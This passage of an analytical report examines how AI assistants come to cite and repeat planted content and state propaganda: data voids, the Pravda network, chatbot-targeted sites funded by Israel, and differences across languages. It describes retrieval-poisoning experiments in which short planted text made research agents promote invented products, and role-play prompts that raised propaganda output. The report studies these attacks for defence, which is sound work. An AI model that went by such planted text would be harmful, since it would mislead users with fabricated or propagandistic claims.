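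We can't estimate a failure rate from one incident, and the incidents that reach the news are a biased sample. An absurd mistake about a president gets reported, while the same mistake about a small company probably goes unnoticed. The rabies case proves that heavy coverage of a person doesn't protect against every false claim about them, but it doesn't show that famous people are as exposed as obscure ones.

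### When busy discussion raises exposure

Coverage can also make a topic easier to manipulate. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from the ten assistants' answers to 120 ordinary questions. On average, eight of the ten sites each assistant cited most allowed the public to publish. Professional publishers also use some of those sites, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the cited pages amateurs wrote. But even when a topic has thousands of pages, assistants may draw their answers from a few sites where anyone can post.

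In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how a short comment could affect deep-research agents on much-discussed topics. These agents are AI assistants that run many searches and then write a long report with citations. The researchers gave three openly available agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including dating apps, brunch and how to cancel a cable contract. Pages from sites that host users' posts made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming up for differently worded questions.

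The researchers then simulated an attack without touching the live web. They intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the excerpt from one frequently retrieved page. Success required two steps:

P(report names the invention) = P(agent receives the altered page) × P(report names it, once received)

An agent called Co-STORM named the invention in about 31% of its reports (0.606 × 0.506). The other two agents named it in 37% and 22% of theirs.

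Existing coverage could protect a topic at either step. At the first, more discussion left the topic more exposed. One of the agents repeatedly retrieved 48 different user-written pages about cancelling a cable contract but only one about weight-loss supplements, and the altered text almost never reached any agent on the supplement topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sites such as those of health authorities dominate the results for supplements. Both topics have plenty of coverage but differ in who can write it, so a count of pages would not have shown which was more exposed.

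At the second step, surrounding material gave limited protection against the planted text. In another test, the agents read whole discussion threads with a longer planted passage at the end. The passage made up less than 4% of everything they retrieved, yet when agents retrieved it, 30% to 53% of their reports named the invention.

The type of question probably explains part of this. Someone who asks for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin wants a list, and an invented restaurant can appear alongside three real ones without contradicting any reviews. Existing coverage protects better against a claim that contradicts it. Plausibility also seemed to matter. Once the altered page had reached an agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers guess that language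 models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

These percentages should not be applied to the assistants people use now. The three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose topics on which people value one another's advice and someone could gain from manipulation. Commercial products also differ widely in how often they cite user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research.

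The protection that supplements seemed to have did not extend to every question about them. After moderators of online supplement communities said people were already planting content there, Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on 460 questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The altered text reached the agent for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist. The questions came from posts in those communities, which probably made user-written pages more likely to turn up. Still, a health agency's advice on weight loss does little to answer a question about a compound the agency has never mentioned.

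## The Pravda network: flooding or gaps

The best-known attempt to influence AI assistants by publishing in bulk is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by March 2025 it covered 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimates that they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

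The American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the Pravda network appeared to target chatbots rather than human readers, and Sadeghi takes the same view. Researchers disagree about whether all this publishing works and, if so, why.

### Two explanations for the same citations

The American Sunlight Project calls the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI, emphasizes quantity, saying that AI assistants are almost certain to repeat a falsehood once dozens of sites have carried it.

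Part of this thesis is about training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched for the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't check whether models had learned from these articles, because the model it tested had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. The dispute so far has therefore been mostly about retrieval.

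Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, that a chatbot cites Pravda when it can find nothing better. A user receives a false answer only if the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail, so most people will rarely see one. They also warn against accepting the network's own account of its influence, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate theirs to justify their budgets.

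The two explanations are partly compatible. A chatbot can cite Pravda in a data void only if Pravda has published on that topic, and a network that republishes everything will fill many voids by accident. Sadeghi had already combined the two ideas in June 2025, four months before Alyukov and colleagues published. Sadeghi's example of propaganda exploiting a void was the story of the invented Danish pilot.

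The remaining dispute is whether sheer quantity can also change the answers to questions that reliable sources have covered well. If it can, every subject that Russian state media care about is exposed; otherwise, a forecaster can ignore most of those 3.6 million articles and look for gaps in reliable coverage.

### Five audits, five definitions of failure

Five audits are relevant here, and their headline rates range from 5% to 71%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted.

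NewsGuard asked about false claims it already knew the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues took five of NewsGuard's questions and added three about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. They also added five questions with details copied from Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok all 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern.

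*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) chose its questions by subject instead of starting from false claims. The study, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked 15 questions in each of five languages about NATO, peace talks, Ukrainian conscription, refugees and war crimes.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded this fake human rights organisation, which is under US and EU sanctions. One of its claims is that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

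For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) looked for data voids by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered.

| Auditor | Date | Scale | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 10 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
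| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 416 answers, 4 chatbots | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| | | | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 300 answers, 4 chatbots | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues | July 2026 | About 3,000 answers, 5 models | Endorsing the propaganda or treating it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| GDI | October 2026 | 128 answers from each of 2 models | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |

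The GDI figures fall a long way under a stricter definition. Russia's Defence Ministry announced in July 2026 that its troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Most readers would call that a good answer, but under GDI's definition it repeats the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is:

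Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34

The Demos rate of 16.6% could as easily have been 47.5%, depending on which answers count as failures. The higher figure includes the further 30.9% of answers that, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions. About 52% of answers rejected the claims.

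Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that repeat a false claim with a disclaimer as failures, and of publishing neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* breaks down the 570 answers in NewsGuard's first audit, from 2024: 152 repeated a false claim without a disclaimer, 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, and 389 did not repeat one. NewsGuard's headline figure of 31.75% combines the first two groups. Without the answers that carried disclaimers, it would have been 26.7%. If the 2025 audit was similar, counting such answers as failures explains about five points of the gap between 33% and 5%, and most of the gap must have another cause.

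Timing may explain part of the difference in results. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test a month after NewsGuard had publicised the problem, and by May NewsGuard found that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites. The studies also tested different models. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model, GPT-4.1 Mini, which only software developers could use.

Two of the auditors also have something to promote. NewsGuard offers AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which supplies debunked claims and tracks the websites behind influence campaigns. GDI presents a list of sites to exclude as a partial solution to the problem it measured. Alyukov and colleagues declared no funding for their study and no competing interests. A commercial interest is a good reason to want an auditor's full list of questions, since the choice of questions can change the rate a great deal, but it doesn't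 make the rate wrong.

### How the questions move the rate

Comparisons within a single audit show this best, because the chatbots and the scoring stay the same. Maristany de las Casas asked about each topic in three ways. Answers included a Russian state-attributed source 11% of the time for neutral questions, such as whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, 18% for loaded questions, and 24% for requests for evidence supporting a pro-Russian position. The 24% is hard to call a failure rate, since a user who asks for Russia's case will naturally get some Russian sources.

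The swing was much larger in Armenia. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, tested four chatbots for CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, on seven false narratives from the campaign before the June 2026 parliamentary election. Across the 504 answers they collected, neutral questions produced propaganda 7.2% of the time, and questions with a false premise 4.2%. The rate was 53.3% when the chatbot was asked to argue for the narrative in a role such as a pro-Russian analyst. An auditor could have used any of these rates as the headline result, but only the first two apply to people who want information. The third mostly measures how readily a chatbot follows instructions.

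The differences between narratives are more useful to a forecaster than any of the averages. When asked neutral questions, chatbots confirmed the narrative that world-famous artists had criticised Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan in 11 of 24 answers, whereas the other six narratives together produced one failure in about 144. The narrative about artists grew out of faked videos of two rock singers, which CivilNet had debunked months earlier. But the debunking didn't answer the broader question of whether any famous artist had criticised Pashinyan, and reporters had no reason to write about artists who had said nothing. Gemini also named two artists for whom Hovhannisyan and colleagues could find no such statements, so it may have made up part of its answer rather than drawn it all from planted content.

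Pravda citations were just as concentrated. All 34 in the study by Alyukov and colleagues came from five of the 13 questions, according to its appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). With 32 answers to each question, the rates by group were:

| Questions | Answers citing Pravda | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, widely debunked claims (3) | 0 of 96 | 0% |
| NewsGuard's questions (5) | 14 of 160 | 9% |
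| Niche claims from Pravda stories (5) | 20 of 160 | 12.5% |

The best comparison is between two nearly identical questions. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. When the question said "Armenia" instead, Copilot cited Pravda all eight times. This is what the data-void thesis predicts, since the claim about Ukraine was widely debunked and the one about Armenia was niche.

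This is still a small sample to generalize from. Two of the five niche questions drew no Pravda citations, including one about NATO generals supposedly killed by a missile in Sumy. Five questions drew citations, none of them broad, but a random pick of five would also have missed all three broad questions about one time in five. The chatbot mattered at least as much as the question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network.

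Gemini showed no Pravda links, yet it supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. That works out to 14 of the study's 21 false answers. Gemini may have read Pravda pages without linking to them, drawn on other sources, or made mistakes on its own. In any of these cases, data voids are a better explanation for where the citations appeared than for where the false answers came from.

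### What would separate flooding from gaps

The theses lead to different predictions when the amounts of Pravda material and reliable coverage vary independently. In the table, "grooming" means the strong version of the grooming thesis, in which enough Pravda material can overwhelm good coverage.

| | Little reliable coverage | Much reliable coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Few Pravda articles | Data-void thesis: high risk. Grooming: low risk | Both: low risk |
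| Many Pravda articles | Both: high risk | Data-void thesis: low risk. Grooming: high risk |

An audit can distinguish the theses only if it compares claims in the top left with claims in the bottom right. None of the five was designed to do this. NewsGuard picked claims because the network had spread them, and published no comparison between well-covered and neglected ones. GDI tested only data voids, so its 70% cannot show that voids are worse than other topics. The Demos claims came from a different propaganda outlet, and the models probably rejected them partly because they were absurd.

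Alyukov and colleagues came closest. The network had probably written often about their three broad claims, which would put those claims in the bottom right, and none of the 96 answers about them cited Pravda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also asked about much-reported subjects, and only two links in its 300 answers led to the network. On war crimes, the chatbots often cited United Nations press releases and Reuters instead. Nearly a quarter of answers about conscription cited Russian state-attributed sources, more than for any other topic. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may explain such differences, but did not measure coverage.

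This evidence favours the data-void thesis for retrieval, but some of the effect may come from how the questions were worded. The niche questions concerned neglected claims, but they also closely followed the content of Pravda's own stories, and borrowing phrases from the planted page raised success rates in the 56-claim experiment. A better audit would ask about every claim in equally plain words, and would count the Pravda articles and the reliable reports on each claim beforehand. Counting the Pravda articles is feasible because the research group CheckFirst maintains a database of the network's output, which DFRLab used for its own sampling.

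Blocking the network has not yet shown which of the theses is right. When some chatbots stopped citing Pravda in May 2025, NewsGuard found that they repeated the same narratives from other Russian sources. GDI had Claude answer questions with and without a block on 191 sites. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 and 13 of 34). Both results suggest that the Pravda sites are replaceable. Supporters of the data-void thesis would expect that, because any other page can fill the gap, and so would Sadeghi, who blames the saturation of the web with a narrative rather than any one source of it.

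### What state-backed campaigns write about

The Pravda network copies what others publish, so its output says little about how anyone picks a topic. Planning documents and contracts say more.

*Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, May 2026) describes files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow public relations firm that works for Russia's presidential administration. One file, which the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* gives in English, lists eight projects. Two are online encyclopedias modelled on Wikipedia. The one aimed at Germany already has more than 200,000 pages in its database, and the one aimed at Armenia has more than 50,000. For each, the plan sets a monthly target of 100 edited articles and 500 rounds of "training" six AI platforms on them. These targets and page counts are the agency's own, and it has reason to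 inflate them when reporting to its funders.

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, report that under the agency's plan for Armenia, editors would watch which pages attracted the most readers and insert their narratives there. The agency therefore planned to follow demand rather than look for subjects with little or no coverage. The proposal dates from 14 April, less than two months before the election. Baker and Bengani found three such sites for Armenia. Their hosting company suspended them two days after the vote, which Pashinyan won decisively.

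The same files document false stories about leaders whom journalists cover every day. One was that Pashinyan had bought a villa in France, which the agency credited with 10.6 million views. Another, credited with 86 million, was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought apartments in Dubai for his mother. Both leaders were as well covered as any subject in the region, but each story created its own data void, as the one about the Danish pilot had.

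Campaigns on behalf of Israel are easier to document, because US law requires agents of foreign governments to file their contracts and materials. The campaigns' pages count as planted content whether or not they are accurate. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's re-election campaign, registered a company called Clock Tower X to work for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes a clause in its contract about websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the contract is worth $46.5 million and that most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month.

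The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identifies 11 of these sites, on subjects including the war in Iran, the US-Israeli alliance, Israeli technology and international law. All disclose that Clock Tower X runs them for Israel. Parscale told the newspaper that the work corrects false claims by Iran and that the filings make it transparent.

A second contractor, Piro, set up the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like a think tank. In its filing, Piro (2026) named its client as a German branch of the Havas advertising group, acting for Israel's government advertising agency. The institute published 124 reports in nine days, according to a Guardian count cited by Gizmodo. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that many of the titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether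 Israel is deliberately starving Gaza, a question that already has extensive coverage. The institute discloses its funding and, according to The Jerusalem Post, does not call itself independent. One of its reports contradicts an Israeli government argument about foreign funding of American universities.

One of Piro's filings contains a particularly clear case of a topic that is not a void. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refuted all 20 versions of that antisemitic conspiracy theory put to it. On Reddit, 56% of relevant posts affirmed the theory and 8% corrected it. The institute therefore published on a question that ChatGPT already answered correctly. It also noted that American searches for "Rothschild" had reached a record in February 2026, and Hanover Institute (2026) ranks related search terms by how fast interest in them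 is growing, so someone there is evidently tracking what people search for.

Evidence on whether these sites change AI answers is mixed. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis said that Parscale's campaign was working, but the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites. In *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, Midlane (2026) found no use of Hanover by ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. But Jerusalem Post reporters found that Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover when they asked whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral, which is almost word for word the title of a Hanover report.

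The topics most likely to be targeted are therefore often not the ones where manipulation is most likely to succeed. These campaigners chose elections, wars and disputes that already had large audiences, and such topics also tend to get the most coverage from reliable sources. Both likelihoods are high when a campaigner invents a specific event involving a famous person or an ongoing conflict. Defenders can't list those invented events in advance, but they can list the people and conflicts, and use election dates to decide when to start checking.

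However, the sample is skewed because it includes only campaigns by governments whose contractors filed paperwork in Washington or had their documents leaked. A campaign on an obscure subject would also be less likely to interest a journalist, so campaigns may favor prominent topics less than it appears.

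## How exposure differs by language

The largest study to compare English, Russian and Latvian found that questions asked in Latvian lacked a reliable answer less often, even though far fewer people write in Latvian. This suggests that a lack of content alone does not determine how easily a topic can be manipulated.

### The Latvian election

In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026. The assistants were Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search product and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences 34.6% of the time in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, which has the fewest speakers of the three. The rate also varied substantially between assistants. The researchers work for the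 NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which is accredited by NATO but outside its command structure.

Most of these sources were overt Russian state media and institutions that publish mainly for human readers, not planted content. The covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. If each affected answer had one hostile citation, about one Russian-language answer in 300 would have cited the network (0.346 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0035). The share would be a few times higher if affected answers usually had several.

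The answers were also generally factual, so the 34.6% measures source exposure (how often an assistant sends readers to a hostile state's pages) and can't be compared with the 31% success rate for the 56 invented claims. Source exposure still matters because the assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. A Russian-speaking voter who followed the links would often have landed on Russian state media without warning.

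Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. This seems to contradict GDI, which considers the danger greatest where mainstream coverage is absent. Both can be true if the topics with the most hostile citations aren't the ones with the most false answers. Russian state media cover major subjects, as other outlets do, so assistants find and cite them there, but the other outlets' reporting limits what the answer can get wrong. In a data void, there is little or no other reporting to limit errors. A defender who ranked topics by hostile citations would therefore put the well-covered ones first and could miss the questions most likely to produce a false answer.

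The rate did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues infer that the language gap came mainly from how assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. That is reasonable, since a late campaign can't explain a gap that already existed, although a campaign that began well before the study would also have left the rate flat. But the flat rate is weak evidence of how the assistants would cope with a determined attack, because there may not have been one. In Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026), Jānis Sārts, the centre's director, said that Latvia is no longer Russia's top priority for information operations and that the focus had moved to larger allies, where the effects can be greater.

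### Who publishes in a language

The training data for TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages, gives a rough idea of how much text is available in each language. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) lists the amounts left after filtering, in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Language | Text available (billions of tokens) | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
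|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 | 9.8% |
| Russian | 77.5 | 34.6% |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 4.0% |

Russian has about eight times as much text as Latvian and nearly nine times the rate of hostile citations. But the amount of text doesn't predict how languages rank by that rate, in either direction, because English has the most text and ranks second.

Who publishes in each language explains the order better. The Russian state and the media it controls produce a large part of the news in Russian. They also publish in English, where they compete with a far larger number of independent outlets. They publish in Latvian too, but Latvia's own media produce most of the coverage of a Latvian election.

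A modest share of the available pages can affect a large share of answers. Suppose an assistant picks five pages at random from all those relevant to a question, and a fraction *h* of them come from hostile-state sources. The chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (1 − h)⁵

If an assistant picked five pages at random and 8% of the available pages were hostile, it would pick at least one hostile page 34% of the time, which is close to the Russian rate. A share of 2% gives roughly the English rate, and 0.8% the Latvian one. Assistants don't pick at random, and five is a made-up number, but the calculation shows that Russian state sources can appear in a third of answers without dominating the search results.

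The researchers also compared Latvia's election with the 2026 election in Sweden, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. That is three-fifths of the Latvian rate, even though Sweden's history and media are very different, so much of the effect seems to come from the language itself. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the higher rate in Latvia to its Russian-language media environment, which reflects Moscow's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. Russian state media may also write more about Latvia than about Sweden, which would give assistants more to cite.

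Tilde, the Latvian company behind TildeOpen, applied special filtering to Russian text when it built the model. It first excluded websites on blacklists of propaganda sources. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted it into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method is crude because it also deletes accurate Russian-language reporting on those subjects, which could leave the model with less information about them.

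Three languages and one main hostile publisher are too few to settle the matter. A stronger test would add a small language whose news a hostile state dominates and a large one in which no such state publishes much. Some older evidence suggests that a language's size alone does not protect it. Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025) cites a 2024 Voice of America test in which Gemini repeated Chinese propaganda when asked in Mandarin about Xi Jinping and Taiwan. It also quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that chatbots fall back on propaganda in languages where state-run media dominate and independent media are scarce.

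### Loaded questions in Latvian

Latvian did not look nearly as safe in a smaller test by the investigative news outlet Re:Baltica. For Re:Baltica's *Experiment*, journalists asked the free versions of five chatbots four questions on themes from Kremlin propaganda, in both Latvian and Russian. One asked for the evidence that fascism was resurgent in the Baltic states. Counting up the propaganda links that the article describes gives these totals:

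| Chatbot | Links in Latvian answers | Links in Russian answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 7 | 18 |
| Claude | 3 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **26** |

Russian answers had more than twice as many propaganda links as Latvian answers, which agrees with the election study. But that study counted answers instead of links, and by that measure the two languages are almost equal. At least one propaganda link appeared in 6 of 20 Latvian answers and 7 of 20 Russian ones. Without Grok, which the election study did not include, the figures are 4 of 16 in Latvian and 3 of 16 in Russian.

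These samples are too small to show that the languages are equally exposed. Still, 30% of the Latvian answers is far above the election study's 4.0%, most likely because of the questions asked. Russian state sites write constantly about fascism in the Baltic states, while Latvian journalists have little reason to cover it because it isn't happening. A small language with a healthy press may be well protected on ordinary election questions but much less protected on topics that only propagandists cover. However, all five chatbots replied that there was no evidence for the claim about fascism.

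All five links to Pravda network sites appeared in Latvian answers. In Russian, the chatbots directly cited the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, along with similar outlets. The Pravda network specialises in translating such material for foreign audiences, so its 1% share of hostile citations across the three languages in the election study may understate its role in the smaller languages.

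### Pages from other languages

An assistant can also read text in languages other than the user's. In April 2025, fact-checkers from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on twelve Russian propaganda narratives in their four languages. Källkritikbyrån, the Swedish member of the group, published the results. The chatbots mostly recognised the propaganda, even in loaded questions such as why Ukraine had started the war.

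The story of the invented Danish pilot was an exception. Denmark's defence minister had publicly denied it in January, so the best information should have been in Danish. Yet when asked in Danish whether a Dane had died in the attack, Copilot said yes and cited the Danish Pravda site as its only source. It also said yes in Swedish, relying on a Romanian Newsweek article based on unconfirmed reports. ChatGPT answered in Danish that the information was conflicting.

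Other answers also drew on pages in other languages. ChatGPT cited the Estonian Pravda site in a Norwegian answer, and Copilot used a controversial Swedish blog to answer a question in Danish about American laboratories in Ukraine. The number of reliable Danish pages would therefore be a poor guide to what an assistant reads when someone asks in Danish. Using foreign-language sources can help small languages, because good reporting in English can fill a gap, but it can also import falsehoods from languages that local fact-checkers don't monitor.

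One question from the Nordic test shows that the harm from citing a bad source can change within a month. The question was about a boy who had walked across the border from Finland into Russia, which media in both countries had covered. In April, ChatGPT cited Pravda pages about the incident in Danish, Finnish and Norwegian, but its account matched Finnish media reports. When the fact-checkers repeated the question in Danish in May, the answer was closer to the Russian version and mentioned the boy's "dissatisfaction with living conditions in Finland". An audit of false claims would have passed the April answers, even though an audit of sources would have flagged them.

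In Armenia, Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked each chatbot every question twice in each of three languages, Armenian, Russian and English. Of the 24 neutral answers about artists criticising the prime minister, 11 affirmed the false story. Only eight of the 24 were in any one language, so the failures must have occurred in at least two. Gemini affirmed the story in Armenian, and Claude, answering in Russian, named the Armenian-American singer Serj Tankian as the most telling example. Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such criticism by Tankian.

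The chatbots almost never failed on neutral questions about the other six narratives, so the choice of question mattered far more here than any difference between languages could have. Across all prompt types, Gemini produced direct propaganda in 36% of its answers, Grok in 19.8%, ChatGPT in 15.6% and Claude in 14.6%, although Claude's low rate partly reflects its 18 refusals. Gemini had the cleanest sources in Re:Baltica's test, so the ranking of assistants is no more stable than the ranking of languages.

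### The model's own bias

A chatbot's answer can change with the language of the question even when its sources don't. When Re:Baltica asked the chatbots in Russian about the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states in 1940, Claude described it as events related to the countries' "accession" to the Soviet Union, and added that most of the international community regards it as an occupation. Re:Baltica reports no propaganda sources for that answer. Claude may have learned the wording in training from how Russian speakers discuss the subject.

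Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of bias in 112 languages. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war, ten times each, for a total of 67,200 scores. Chupilkin then calculated:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

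The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a negative score means the model's answers favor Ukraine. Scores were negative in every language, ranging from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Russian scored −44.97. When Chupilkin assigned scores to countries based on their official languages, the average was −47.92, close to the score for Russian. Latvia's score was among the most pro-Ukrainian, just behind Ukraine's.

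Russian therefore stands out much more in the sources assistants cite than in the opinions models express. Blocking Russian state websites would reduce the problem with sources but might not affect the opinions.

In Chupilkin's study, countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning scores also tended to view Russia more favourably in surveys (a correlation of 0.57) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71). Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the training text, but did not trace any narrative through it. Ordinary writing by people who hold these views would produce the same pattern. In the smallest languages, such as Sango, a model may understand the text so poorly that it gives lukewarm scores to both sides, which would move the balance towards zero without any Russian influence.

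How much exposure differs by language also depends on the strength of the model. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026) describes how the Institute of the Estonian Language and the disinformation specialists of Propastop tested various models on Kremlin narratives about Estonia in Estonian, English and Russian. The best models resisted fairly well in all three languages. Cheaper and open models did markedly worse in Russian, and the weaker systems' results differed between languages by as much as 15%. Krister Kruusma, one of the researchers, pointed out that many institutions can use only open models. A public service built on one could therefore give its Russian-speaking users worse answers than a test of ChatGPT or Claude would suggest.

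Adapting a model to a threatened country's language doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to disinformation. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. They asked about ten wartime narratives, including denial of the massacre in Bucha. When they asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented version resisted the disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented version rejected it most strongly. A defender has to test a model in each language its users speak, because its intended audience doesn't reliably predict how well it resists disinformation.

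### Very small languages

Latvian is small compared with Russian or English, but it has national media, professional fact-checkers and nearly ten billion tokens of usable text. Latgalian, a regional language of eastern Latvia, has about ten million tokens in the TildeOpen data, roughly a thousandth as much. At 500 tokens an article, that is 20,000 articles, about as many as the American Sunlight Project counted from the Pravda network in 48 hours. A language with hardly any publishers of its own may not have the protection that Latvian gets from its publishers.

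In many such languages, Wikipedia makes up a large part of the text online, and much of what it contains may be unreliable. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Models that learn from these pages may translate the language badly, and people can then use those models to produce more bad pages.

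In an extreme case, non-speakers using machine translation had written much of the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes pages with meaningless words and factual absurdities that looked plausible only to outsiders. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many of the articles unreadable or wrong. The Wikimedia movement's Language Committee has accepted a proposal to close the edition. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible.

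Nobody appears to have planted these errors. The contributors trusted a tool whose output they couldn't read. Accidental errors are scattered across subjects and serve no one's purpose, whereas a manipulator picks a question and supplies a particular false answer. But the conditions that let the errors survive would also help a manipulator, since few readers could spot a false page. Closing the edition removes bad text but adds no good text, so the data voids remain.

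Most of the known Wikipedia links to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network are in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links across 44 language editions, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. The other 42 editions had 405 in total, or about ten each. Larger editions have more pages where a link can be placed, so these totals don't show which edition has the highest proportion of affected articles. They do suggest that pro-Kremlin material is concentrated in the languages of the war's audiences rather than in the editions with the fewest editors.

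Planted content would have a high chance of succeeding in a language like Greenlandic, but few people ask assistants questions in it, and there is little sign so far of anyone trying. Russian has a large audience and a state that already publishes for it. A defender with a limited budget therefore has more reason to test Latvian election questions in Russian than in Latgalian. Greenlandic would quickly become a higher priority if someone took an interest in Greenland's politics and its voters began asking assistants about them in Greenlandic.

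## Breaking news and the first hours of a crisis

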